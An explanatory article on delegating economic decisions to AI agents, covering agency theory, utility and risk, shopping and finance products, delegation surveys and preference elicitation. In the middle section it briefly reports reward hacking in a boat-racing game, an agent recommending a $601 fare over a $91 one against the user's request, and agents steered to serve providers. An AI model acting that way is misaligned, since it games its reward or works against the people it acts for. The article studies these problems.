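# Using AI to make economic decisions on people's behalf, and how to align those decisions with what people want

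## What does it mean for an AI to make an economic decision for someone?

An economic decision is a choice about what to do with money, property or working time, such as buying, selling, saving, investing, insuring, borrowing or taking a job. People have long handed some of these choices to brokers, estate agents or knowledgeable relatives, and they can now hand them to software. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a system that used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the term "proxy consumer" for an AI that recommends or makes purchases on a person's behalf.

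The person an AI acts for is called its principal, a term from law and economics. A bank's AI that scores a loan application also makes an economic decision, but its principal is the bank, not the applicant whom the decision affects.

"AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and points out that even the leading AI companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool ...". LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. For economic decisions, the useful distinction is that an AI agent takes actions, such as searching, bargaining or paying, as well as giving answers. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint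 paper by four British regulators, is a little stricter. It does not count a chatbot that only looks up live prices as an agent, but it does count a system that receives the request "find me a holiday within X budget and book it", breaks it into steps and carries them out.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a decision passes to the agent varies a good deal.

| Degree | Everyday example | What the person still does |
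|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent compares home insurance policies and recommends one | Chooses and buys |
| Action after approval | The agent fills a supermarket basket and waits | Checks the basket and presses "pay" |
| Action within a mandate | The agent books a hotel in Chicago for Friday, for at most $150 | Sets the task and the limits beforehand |
| Standing authority | The agent reorders coffee and cat food whenever they run low | Looks at the bill afterwards, or doesn't |

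A mandate is the authority that a person gives an agent. It defines what the agent may do, up to what amount, and for how long. Standing authority is an open-ended mandate, under which the agent decides whether to act as well as how.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly sort agents by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They mainly argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a small, well-defined job. So a better model leads to more delegation only if someone chooses to delegate more.

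Even when an AI only gives advice, it makes much of the choice by drawing up the shortlist. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a catalogue of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 PhD programmes and had them recommend five. A user who picks freely among the five has still let an AI reject 195 options that the user never saw. "Delegated decision" therefore covers choices that the AI makes and the person only approves.

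How much an agent should do without asking can also change from one purchase to the next. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) describes a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and whose agent finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker that suits her well. The agent can be right that she would want the sneaker and still need her approval to buy it. The paper names four considerations other than her taste: whether the product information settles her worry about fit, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with her limit, and whether the purchase is urgent.

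### Why an agent without interests can still fail

Economists studied delegation long before people could delegate to software. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract under which people (the principals) engage someone else (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions (reproduced in Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory*). The principal-agent problem arises because human agents have their own interests and often know things the principal does not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses an example from the older literature, in which a garage that rewards its mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs the car needs. Customers can count repairs but cannot easily judge a diagnosis. A fixed wage would remove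 the mechanics' reason to invent work, but also some of their reason to work hard. Contracts can reduce this kind of loss but generally cannot eliminate it.

An AI agent has no personal expenses and earns no commission, and in principle its goal is whatever its designer set. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, argue that even when an AI has no preferences of its own, a new form of the principal-agent problem arises because people cannot fully articulate what they want.

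Training also causes problems, because developers often shape an AI by rewarding some of its behaviour, and the reward only stands in for what they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It spun in circles around the targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. More generally, Hadfield and Koh say that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising.

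An AI agent with no interests of its own may still not be neutral. Priyanshu and colleagues treat an agent as a system with inputs and outputs and measure its behavior, without assuming that it has intentions. In one of their trials, a user wanted the cheapest fare to Chicago, and the agent had access to three emails about the user's finances. It recommended a $601 business-class seat even though a $91 ticket was available and it stood to gain nothing from the more expensive one.

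The companies around the agent have interests, and a provider may earn more from some of the agent's choices than from others. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" separately from the errors that even faithful agents make. The errors are the better place to begin, since they would remain even if every provider were honest.

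### No instruction covers every case

Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, paid per box. Halfway through the job, a vase of water appears in the path. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this pair to introduce incomplete contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, because some circumstances are unforeseen, too expensive to write down, or impossible for a court to verify. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics with Bengt Holmström, and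 Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* credits Hart with fundamental work on this branch of contract theory.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. The worker knows that breaking the vase would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least some embarrassment, and so treats "don't break things" as part of the deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will need similar access to outside norms. They were writing in 2018, with robots and bare reward functions in mind. Most agents in 2026 run on language models, whose training text covers common norms such as not breaking things, but not how much a particular traveller minds a night in an airport. Gaps about personal preferences like this matter most when an AI spends somebody's money.

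*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two reasons why an agent may fail to learn its principal's full preferences. First, the principal cannot state them completely or consistently. Nobody could rank the entire Netflix catalogue for an agent, for example. Second, the agent may misread what the principal did state, through a wrong inference or a hallucination (false information generated by a language model). Both problems get worse as the number of relevant considerations grows. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours' noise, the layout, the age of the roof and the resale value. Small errors in conveying each of these can together lead the agent to choose the wrong house.

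### The cheapest flight

Ellis and Huang illustrate the principal's side of this with a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an extremely long layover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ticket is $120 cheaper than the next one but adds a 14-hour layover, and that the traveller values an hour at $15. The agent has followed its instructions, but the layover costs the traveller 14 × $15 = $210, leaving them $90 worse off.

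The same ticket would suit someone who values their time at less than about $8.57 an hour ($120 ÷ 14). A student who values an hour at $5, for example, comes out $50 ahead. The agent cannot work out which of these people it is working for from general knowledge about flights.

In this version the instruction is at fault, because the traveller never mentioned layovers. If they had written "cheapest, but no long waits" and the agent had taken "long" to mean more than a day, the agent's interpretation would be at fault. How much the traveller delegated also matters. An agent that had to ask for approval would have given the traveller a chance to notice the layover, as long as its summary showed more than the price. An agent allowed to pay without approval may already have bought a nonrefundable ticket.

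### Preference, utility and risk

A preference is a ranking of options. The traveller prefers the dearer flight without the layover to the cheap one with it. A stated preference is one that a person puts into words, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. Utility is a number for each option, chosen so that the options a person prefers get the higher numbers. For the traveller a simple utility function would be

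utility = −(price in dollars) − 15 × (hours of layover).

If the two tickets cost $900 and $1,020, the cheaper one scores −900 − 210 = −1,110 and the more expensive one scores −1,020. The difference is the same $90 as before.

Most economic decisions have uncertain results, so economists describe them as choices between lotteries, even when the options are insurance policies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) sets out the standard approach, expected utility theory, which scores each option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising that sum. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People break these conditions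 in experiments, so the theory works better as a standard for judging decisions than as a description of how people think.

Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a riskier one whose average payoff is the same or higher. Suppose a traveller with $1,300 in the bank is choosing between two tickets. The safe one costs $400 and leaves $900. The risky one costs $300, but it has a tight connection, and there is a one in ten chance that the traveller will miss it and have to spend another $900. The risky ticket therefore leaves $1,000 nine times out of ten and $100 otherwise, an average of $910, which is $10 more than the safe one. But suppose the traveller's utility is the square root of the money left, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The safe ticket then has a utility of 30, while the risky one has an expected utility of 0.9 × 31.6 + 0.1 × 10, or about 29.5,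 so this traveller should pay for the safe ticket. A richer traveller, or one who is less bothered by losses, might sensibly choose the risky one. An agent told only to "keep costs down" has to assume some attitude to risk, and the traveller may never learn which.

### What "aligned" means

Naudé summarises the usual definition of an aligned AI system as one that does what it is supposed to do and causes no harm. Shahidi and colleagues say that aligning an agent that acts for one person, the principal, involves both finding out what that person prefers and acting on those preferences. Their account of alignment includes the principal-agent problem from economics, which assumes the preferences are known and concerns only whether the agent acts on them.

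That still leaves open what the agent should match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and moral values. For decisions about one person's money, these reduce to three standards, with some loss of detail, and moral values mostly limit what the agent may do to other people.

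Following the instruction means doing what the principal said. The agent that bought the layover meets this standard, which is the easiest to check. Gabriel objects to it using the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

Satisfying the preference means choosing what the principal would rank highest, whether or not they said so. By this standard, the agent should have spent the extra $120. But people also prefer things out of ignorance, addiction or low expectations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about preferences that AI systems infer from clicks and other choices. Those preferences may be misinformed or harmful, and people may click on things that do them no good.

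Serving the principal's interest means choosing what is good for them, including their health, security and ability to pay next month's bills. This is usually also what they prefer. But suppose the traveller would gladly pay for the quicker flight, and could do so only by adding to a credit card debt they already cannot repay. They still prefer the quicker flight, though the 14-hour layover, or no trip at all, may be better for them. Whether an agent has any right to put the traveller's interest ahead of their preference is disputed.

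## What do AI systems already decide for people, and what do people want to hand over?

Software was managing people's savings long before anyone could chat with it. Betterment, one of the first robo-advisers (automated investment services), opened to American savers in 2010. A robo-adviser asks customers about their goals and how large a loss they could bear, spreads their money across a mix of funds, and then buys and sells to keep the mix on target without asking again. Customers give it standing authority only for this narrow job. Shopping tools, by contrast, covered a huge range of products but decided very little. Keepa, for instance, tracks the price of a product on Amazon and emails the shopper when it falls to a chosen level, as Chen explains in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (2026).

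Language-model agents can range as widely as the shopping tools and can also act. OpenAI's Operator, an early attempt, was a separate product for about half a year before OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT in July 2025. That autumn, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy some products within a ChatGPT conversation. In March 2026, it scaled the feature back and returned checkout to the merchants.

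From November 2025, American shoppers could set a target price for an item and have Google buy it when the price fell to that level, at first from Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify stores, according to Engadget's *Google adds agentic AI checkout to shopping*. In February 2026, Google let shoppers buy Etsy and Wayfair products inside its conversational search and its Gemini chatbot, which Shopifreaks' *Google launches agentic commerce features with Etsy and Wayfair* (2026) describes as an answer to Instant Checkout. In October, Google introduced Universal Cart, which holds items from several retailers and tracks their prices, as Ganapathy announced in *An intelligent new shopping cart* (2026).

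The November 2026 version of Gemini is closer to a general personal assistant. Google made its Task mode, which had cost $19.99, free in six countries (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026). Task mode can draw on a user's emails, calendar, saved passwords and payment cards. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) relays examples from Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced it. Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service for the family minivan. It traced a surprise $389 electricity bill to a heat pump switching on at peak prices. It also bought a phone charger after asking about wattage and colour. Google chose these examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it succeeds.

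### What the products do without asking

Press coverage tends to make these products sound more independent than they are. With Google's "Buy for Me", the AI tracks the price and fills in the checkout details, but the shopper still decides whether to buy. "We'll always ask for your permission first", Google promises in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*. When the price drops, the shopper gets a notification that leads to a page with the product, the merchant, the old and new prices, the delivery address and the payment method. According to Google's instructions, the purchase goes through only after the shopper taps a button on that page. Chen's account leaves out this approval step, saying that the purchase is completed as soon as the price condition is met, with no manual checkout.

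Google says that if the total rises between the shopper's tap and the purchase, the order fails and the shopper pays nothing. If the wrong item arrives, Google tells the shopper to contact the merchant.

Amazon has a feature with the same name, which it began testing in April 2025. The customer checks the order in Amazon's app, and an Amazon agent then places it on another brand's website. In November 2025, Amazon added an auto-buy option to its shopping assistant, Rufus. The customer sets a target price, Rufus buys the item when it reaches that price, and the customer can cancel afterwards. A customer who is asleep or busy and misses the notification has therefore bought the item, whereas with Google's version they would have bought nothing.

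Google's more general agents fall in between. Android Authority reports that Gemini Spark can work in the user's own browser with their logged-in accounts, and that it prepares a booking but leaves the final confirmation to the user. In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google tells users not to type payment details into the conversation and to avoid scheduling tasks they consider sensitive, because Gemini can make mistakes. With Task mode, users can set a hard spending cap before the agent shops.

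The technology for AI agents to buy things without a person watching already exists. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a shared set of rules for payments started by agents. According to PPC Land, the user specifies acceptable brands or products and a maximum amount, and the system records this permission in a digitally signed contract. An April 2026 release added payments made when the user is not present, intended for purchases such as limited-release tickets, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*.

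Some investment platforms already give agents more independence than the shopping products do. Robinhood and Public let American customers connect their own agents, which trade by criteria the customer sets, and Robinhood also lets these agents spend on a credit card. Mills gives these examples in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. So an American can let an agent trade shares unattended but has to confirm before Google buys a discounted charger. The amount at stake evidently doesn't determine how much independence an agent gets. Customers who connect their own agent to a trading account have sought automation, whereas Google offers its checkout to everyone who searches for a product.

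### What the usage figures count

Google, which has an obvious interest in a large number, says that Task mode is rolling out to "hundreds of millions of people". That is how many people can switch it on. The figure doesn't measure how many of them let Task mode buy anything.

Walmart told investors that customers who used Sparky, its shopping assistant, placed orders about 35% larger on average than customers who didn't. Chen points out that Walmart has not disclosed whether Sparky users found better deals or simply bought more. The difference could also arise because people with long shopping lists are more likely to want an assistant. A retailer would be pleased with larger orders in any of these cases, but the customer might not be.

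The Next Web also quotes a McKinsey estimate that shopping through agents could be a $5 trillion market by 2030. McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice to companies deciding whether to enter such markets. Its figure is a forecast of sales, and a sale can count as "agentic" even if a person approved every step.

The most useful data on usage come from a survey that the FCA commissioned for the Mills review. In April 2026 the research company Yonder questioned 5,026 British adults with a bank account (98% of adults have one). Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 92% of them did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and that 16% of those people used AI to help. Most of these AI users wanted information summarised or explained (72%) or asked for suggestions (61%). Only 14% gave an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which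 is about 2% of everyone who did a personal finance task (14% of 16%).

### Which shops let agents in

An agent can finish a purchase only if the shop cooperates, or at least doesn't stop it. Google's checkout uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets an agent and a shop's computers exchange order and payment details. Retailers choose whether to add the checkout button, and Google says they remain the "seller of record", meaning the customer buys from the shop, not from Google.

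Many retailers have agreed, starting with Etsy and Wayfair. Tom's Guide's *Google’s new 'Universal Cart' can monitor prices* lists Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty and Walmart among those due to follow. Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and the department store Simons joined when the service reached Canada in November 2026, as Quintet reports in *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (2026). Walmart has also put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

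Amazon blocked outside agents from its site, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped there for users. When Google launched its checkout that month, Engadget's reporter presumed that Amazon would not take part. Amazon's position became less clear in May 2026, when Google named it among its partners. According to PPC Land, analysts noticed this because of the earlier blocking. Supporting a shared standard doesn't commit Amazon to accepting orders from every agent that uses it.

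Shahidi and colleagues explain why a large platform might hesitate to let customers use their own agents. They distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors. If customers bring their own, the platform saves the cost of running an agent. But it learns less about how they shop, and it has more trouble steering them towards products it wants to sell and keeping them as customers. One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, was working for Amazon at the time, although the paper presents its views as the authors' alone.

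It can be hard for users to notice when a shop doesn't deal with AI agents. Someone who asks an agent to buy the cheapest suitable charger may get the cheapest one from a participating shop, and the order confirmation will look the same whether or not another shop sold one for less. Smaller businesses can also refuse. Gemini tells a business at the start of a call that it is an AI, and the business can opt out of further calls.

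### Why economists expect delegation to spread

Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find sellers, compare them, perhaps bargain, and check that the right thing arrives. Economists call the time and money spent on these tasks transaction costs, and much of the total is people's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents because agents can do this work at very low cost.

They describe two situations in which delegating makes sense. In one, the agent chooses better than the person would have, because it has read more or doesn't get tired. In the other, it chooses about as well or somewhat worse, but saves a lot of effort. Because of the second case, widespread use would not prove that agents choose well. Suppose an agent picks a charger that is $3 worse value than the one its user would have found after 20 minutes of searching. Anyone who values their time at more than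 $9 an hour would still be better off letting the agent do it.

Agents also make it worthwhile to do errands that would take a person too much effort. Few people would collect ten quotes for fixing a sink, but an agent can request all ten at once, keep going after several failures and book the best one. People settle partly because haggling takes time and attention, while an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can negotiate for longer and with more people. In the paper's example, an agent could start negotiating with many owners in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

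Shahidi and colleagues suggest introducing AI agents first in markets where people already pay a human agent, or where a large platform exists because finding a match is difficult, such as property, job search and some investments. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many possible partners, and comparing them takes work. Often one side also has far more practice. A family might buy a home once a decade and face a seller's agent who does this every day. Software that has learned from millions of transactions could narrow that gap.

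They add that people should be slower to delegate a decision that involves many preferences, such as choosing a house, than one that involves few, such as selling it. Property therefore ranks near the top of the list by the first test, but choosing a house ranks lower by the second.

So far the second test has worked better for purchases. Groceries and chargers are among the first things that general agents buy, and hardly anyone employs a human agent to buy them. A charger can be described by wattage, colour and price, and a mistake costs a few dollars. But the first test works well for advice. Yonder found that nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI to do so, as did about a third of those shopping for pensions or investments. People take AI's advice on difficult decisions but let it carry out only easy ones. A forecast that treats taking advice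 as equivalent to delegating will probably overestimate how many difficult decisions people delegate.

### The forecast of continuous finance

The Mills review, published in July 2026, predicts a large shift by 2030 towards financial services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". Most households now make financial decisions occasionally, when a policy comes up for renewal or a bill alarms them. With the new services, a person might begin by asking an agent whether they pay too much for insurance. The agent would explain the policy, compare alternatives and point out exclusions, and later switch them to a better policy within limits they had set.

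The argument for letting AI agents manage people's money rests on how much people lose by doing nothing. Only 9% of British adults take traditional financial advice, and 30% have life or income protection insurance. About £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, and the banks left their rates unchanged, savers would gain £3 billion a year. Much of that would go to people who had never got round to switching, and they wouldn't need to get better at finance.

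Mills's detailed forecast is more cautious than the headline. He borrows the five roles that Feng and colleagues defined, from operator to observer, and mostly expects people to guide their agents or approve what they propose. He expects people to merely observe only "in rare cases". Even this depends on firms and regulators improving reliability, access to data, proof of identity and compensation when things go wrong. He calls regular delegation of important financial decisions "uncertain", and recommends that the FCA support trusted technical standards for it. An agent that watches an account all day but asks before every transfer would fit his prediction of continuous finance while still leaving the decisions to the person.

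### What British adults say they would use

To find out whether people want such agents, Yonder had each respondent read about three versions of an AI for one area of finance. The first only made recommendations, the second could act but asked for permission each time, and the third acted alone on rules the person had set and reported what it had done. For insurance, the third version might be instructed to keep costs down while maintaining a certain level of cover, and would renew or change policies accordingly.

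The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version if it were available now.

| What the AI would handle | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone within rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
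| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The review's finding that one in five British adults are open to AI making decisions for them comes from the 20% in the bottom corner. Of all respondents, 4% would "definitely" use such an agent and 16% "probably" would, which suggests openness more than eagerness. Another 41% would definitely not use one.

Mills also writes that demand is strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, such as debt advice, pensions and investments. That fits the advice people already get from AI, but not the table's results on delegation, where insurance comes first and saving and investing is no more popular than average. Perhaps people favor insurance because it is a chore and the price is easy to see. Moving money between accounts is a simpler job, but it comes last in every column, perhaps because it gives the agent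 direct access to the account.

People want different benefits from an AI agent as it becomes more independent. Yonder estimated which expected benefits were associated with willingness to use each version. Saving time ranked first when the AI made recommendations or asked permission, but only seventh out of eight when it acted alone. In that case, feeling less stressed about money ranked first, followed by a lower chance of mistakes and a lower risk of fraud. These benefits are hard to promise, since more people expected the independent version to increase mistakes than to reduce them. A company that advertises its agent mainly as a time-saver may not be addressing what cautious customers want.

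### What American AI users would hand over

Yonder asked only about finance, whereas *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) compared finance with other areas of life. The study surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before on 45 tasks in nine areas, including travel, health, creative work and personal finance. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to the entire amount (4).

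Travel had the highest average score, 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, 1.51. Personal finance scored 2.07, near the middle, but judgements were split. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 17.0% of finance judgements, the third-highest share of any area, and none of it in 18.7%, the second-highest share. For travel, the figures were 21.1% and 10.4%.

These averages should be read cautiously because few of the tasks involved spending money. The five finance tasks were analysing financial reports, gathering account information in one place, managing subscriptions, budgeting, and monitoring credit. Only managing subscriptions clearly required the AI to commit the person to anything, by cancelling or renewing a service. No task involved choosing a pension or moving savings. The travel tasks included booking flights and hotels, but also making packing lists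 and suggesting restaurants. On average, fewer than 60 people judged each task, so the survey provides little evidence about flight booking alone.

Trust in the AI was the best predictor of willingness to delegate. With other factors held constant, a person who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted to delegate about 0.47 points more. Willingness was also 0.16 points higher among people who had used AI for the same task before, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of expected savings. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate a little less. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after accounting for the other factors, even though finance tied with mental health for the highest level of concern. These results don't show that raising trust would increase delegation, because people who like the idea of handing over a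 task may well rate the AI as more trustworthy in the same questionnaire.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person makes the final decision. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another would let an agent cancel a subscription but wanted proof that it had done so. Requests for help or collaboration appeared in 66.2% of all the written answers, requests for the AI to carry out a task in 48.0%, and both in 25.6%.

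Only 8.8%, however, explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule. This is weak evidence that people generally want to keep final authority. The question asked how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval, so some people may have assumed they would have the final say. Yonder's direct comparison is better evidence. Willingness fell from 30% to 20% when the agent didn't ask for permission, which suggests that approval matters a great deal to some people, but that most of those who would accept an agent that asks would also consider one that doesn't.

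In the American survey, the median respondent would pay $10 once or $5 a month to automate a finance task, and $5 once or $3 a month for a travel task. Across all areas, nearly 30% of answers were zero. If users will pay this little, companies that offer capable agents have a reason to look for income elsewhere, such as from sellers.

### Do intentions predict behaviour?

Respondents in both surveys reacted to descriptions of agents; they did not use a real one, risk their own money or deal with a mistake. Yonder's questions allow one check on how firm the answers were. An agent that switches accounts or moves savings by itself needs to see what is in them, but only 13% of Yonder's respondents said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. So at least a third of the 20% who said they would use an independent agent had not accepted a condition that most such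 agents would require.

Actual use is even lower, with about 2% of people who manage money giving an AI ongoing access for that purpose. This doesn't show that the other 18% misjudged what they would do, because few agents of this kind were available in Britain when Yonder asked, and Google still excludes the country from Gemini Spark.

How people use AI's advice is more informative, because they already face that choice. Among people who used AI when shopping for the most common financial products, 62% to 80% compared its advice with other sources and 14% to 25% followed its suggestion, depending on the product. Even these users, who were the most at ease with AI, were far from letting it decide.

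People may also end up delegating more than they now intend to. One member of an FCA focus group expected to let AI "do more things for me" after getting used to it, and Mills thinks behaviour could change quickly as the technology improves. Among existing AI users, 28% would use the independent version, compared with 20% of everyone. Experience with AI may make people more willing to delegate, but the difference fits equally well with enthusiasts having adopted AI first, in which case later users will be harder to persuade. Even in Wheeler and colleagues' sample, where 62% were positive about AI, participants wanted to hand over the entire task in only 15% of cases. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people for a few years, through an agent's successes and at least one expensive error, rather than rely on a single survey.

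Some of the willingness also rests on a mistaken belief about compensation. Yonder asked what people could do if a general chatbot such as ChatGPT gave them bad investment advice. They would have no formal route to compensation, but 41% of those who already used AI for their finances believed they could complain to the firm or the ombudsman. Willingness to use an independent agent was highest, at 51%, among regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or to avoid misleading them. It was 21% among regular users who trusted it to do neither. The more trusting group was also about twice as likely to believe that a complaints route existed. Some of the most willing customers may therefore change their minds when they first try to claim compensation.

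## How can a person tell an AI what they want?

An agent can learn what its principal wants from written instructions, the principal's past choices, or answers to its questions. The traveller who ended up with a 14-hour layover gave only an instruction. If the agent had seen the traveller's old bookings, it might have noticed that the traveller usually paid more to avoid long waits. It could also have asked how much an earlier arrival was worth to them.

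A written instruction can cover situations that have never come up. Someone who has never flown with a baby can still write "no connections under two hours, we'll have a pram". An instruction can also set firm limits, such as a maximum price, and can in principle be as precise as the writer likes. But the writer has to know what matters to them, think of it when writing and put it into words.

An AI can learn from a person's past choices without asking them to explain anything, and each choice already combines everything the person cared about. But past choices don't show why the person made them. A traveller may have taken several cheap flights because they don't mind waiting, because they were short of money that year, or because their employer picked the tickets. The agent can instead ask directly about whatever it is unsure of, but this takes up the person's time and works only if they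 have an answer.

### Working out risk aversion from two choices

Suppose an agent assumes that the person it acts for gets utility x^(1−g) from winning x dollars, where g measures risk aversion. At g = 0 the person cares only about the average payoff, and higher values of g (below 1) mean more caution. The square root used earlier for the two airline tickets is the case g = 0.5.

The principal has preferred $50 for sure to a 50% chance of $120. Under expected utility theory, this means

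50^(1−g) > 0.5 × 120^(1−g).

Dividing by 50^(1−g) and rearranging gives 2.4^(1−g) < 2. So 1 − g is less than ln 2 ÷ ln 2.4, or about 0.79, and g is greater than about 0.21.

The principal also preferred a 50% chance of $200 to $50 for sure. The same steps give 4^(1−g) > 2, so g is below 0.5.

The agent now knows that g lies between 0.21 and 0.5, which is enough to predict some new choices. Anyone in that range would take a 90% chance of $80 over a sure $50. But a 50% chance of $150 is better than the $50 only if g is below about 0.37, so the agent can't tell whether the principal would take it. Offering the principal this choice next would cut the range roughly in half. From the principal's two choices so far, the agent also can't tell how they feel about layovers, or whether the same formula holds when their savings are at stake.

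Mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose the principal's g is 0.3, but they misread the second question and took the $50. The agent would conclude that g is above 0.5. From then on it would turn down a 50% chance of $200 in favour of $50, even though the principal values that chance at $74. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from the record, because someone with g = 0.6 would have made the same two choices deliberately. Statistical models reduce this risk by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, so a single choice makes some values of g less likely without ruling them out. The agent then needs to observe more choices before it can be confident about g.

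### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang used decisions of this kind to compare choices with instructions. In their study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the AI. Any bonus could depend on a lottery the AI had picked, so participants had a reason to write good prompts.

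The table shows how often the AI, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices correctly, depending on the information it had about the person.

| What the AI received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% with the prompt and 74% with the choices is small but statistically reliable. The AI managed 65% with no information, so the prompt added six points and the choices added nine. As few as two choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they were between lotteries on which people reasonably disagree. Choices where one lottery was plainly better helped less because almost everyone answers them the same way.

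A conventional economic model that sums up each person's attitude to risk in one number, like g above, matched 75% of the new choices. The language model therefore used the choices no better than a formula did, although the formula can't take a prompt as input.

Prompts might do worse than choices because words can't capture attitudes to risk, or because people don't find the right words. The second explanation seems more likely, because Claude had the same information and instructions as the participants, and its prompts did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' prompts. Claude also used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the participants, who used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude. Not every model writes good prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4,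 71% of its predictions were correct using its own prompts and 74% using Claude's. An agent could therefore ask the person to make a few choices, draft the instruction itself and let the person correct it.

The experiment gives past choices one advantage, because the 13 new lotteries closely resembled the first 13. In two cases, the researchers only multiplied the prizes by ten. A real agent seldom has a record of past choices this similar to the decision it faces.

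### People who break expected utility theory

Many people prefer $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. (The prizes are invented, but the probabilities come from the experiment.) The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Preferring the sure $30 means that u(30) > 0.8 × u(40), where u is the person's utility and winning nothing counts as zero. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so the person should also prefer the 25% chance of $30. No value of g, and no other utility function, can explain both choices.

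This is a version of the pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a related version, the person chooses between $30 for sure and a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options contain a 75% chance of $30. Replacing that shared part with a 75% chance of nothing produces the same second pair as before. Expected utility theory implies that this swap shouldn't change anyone's choice, but it often does.

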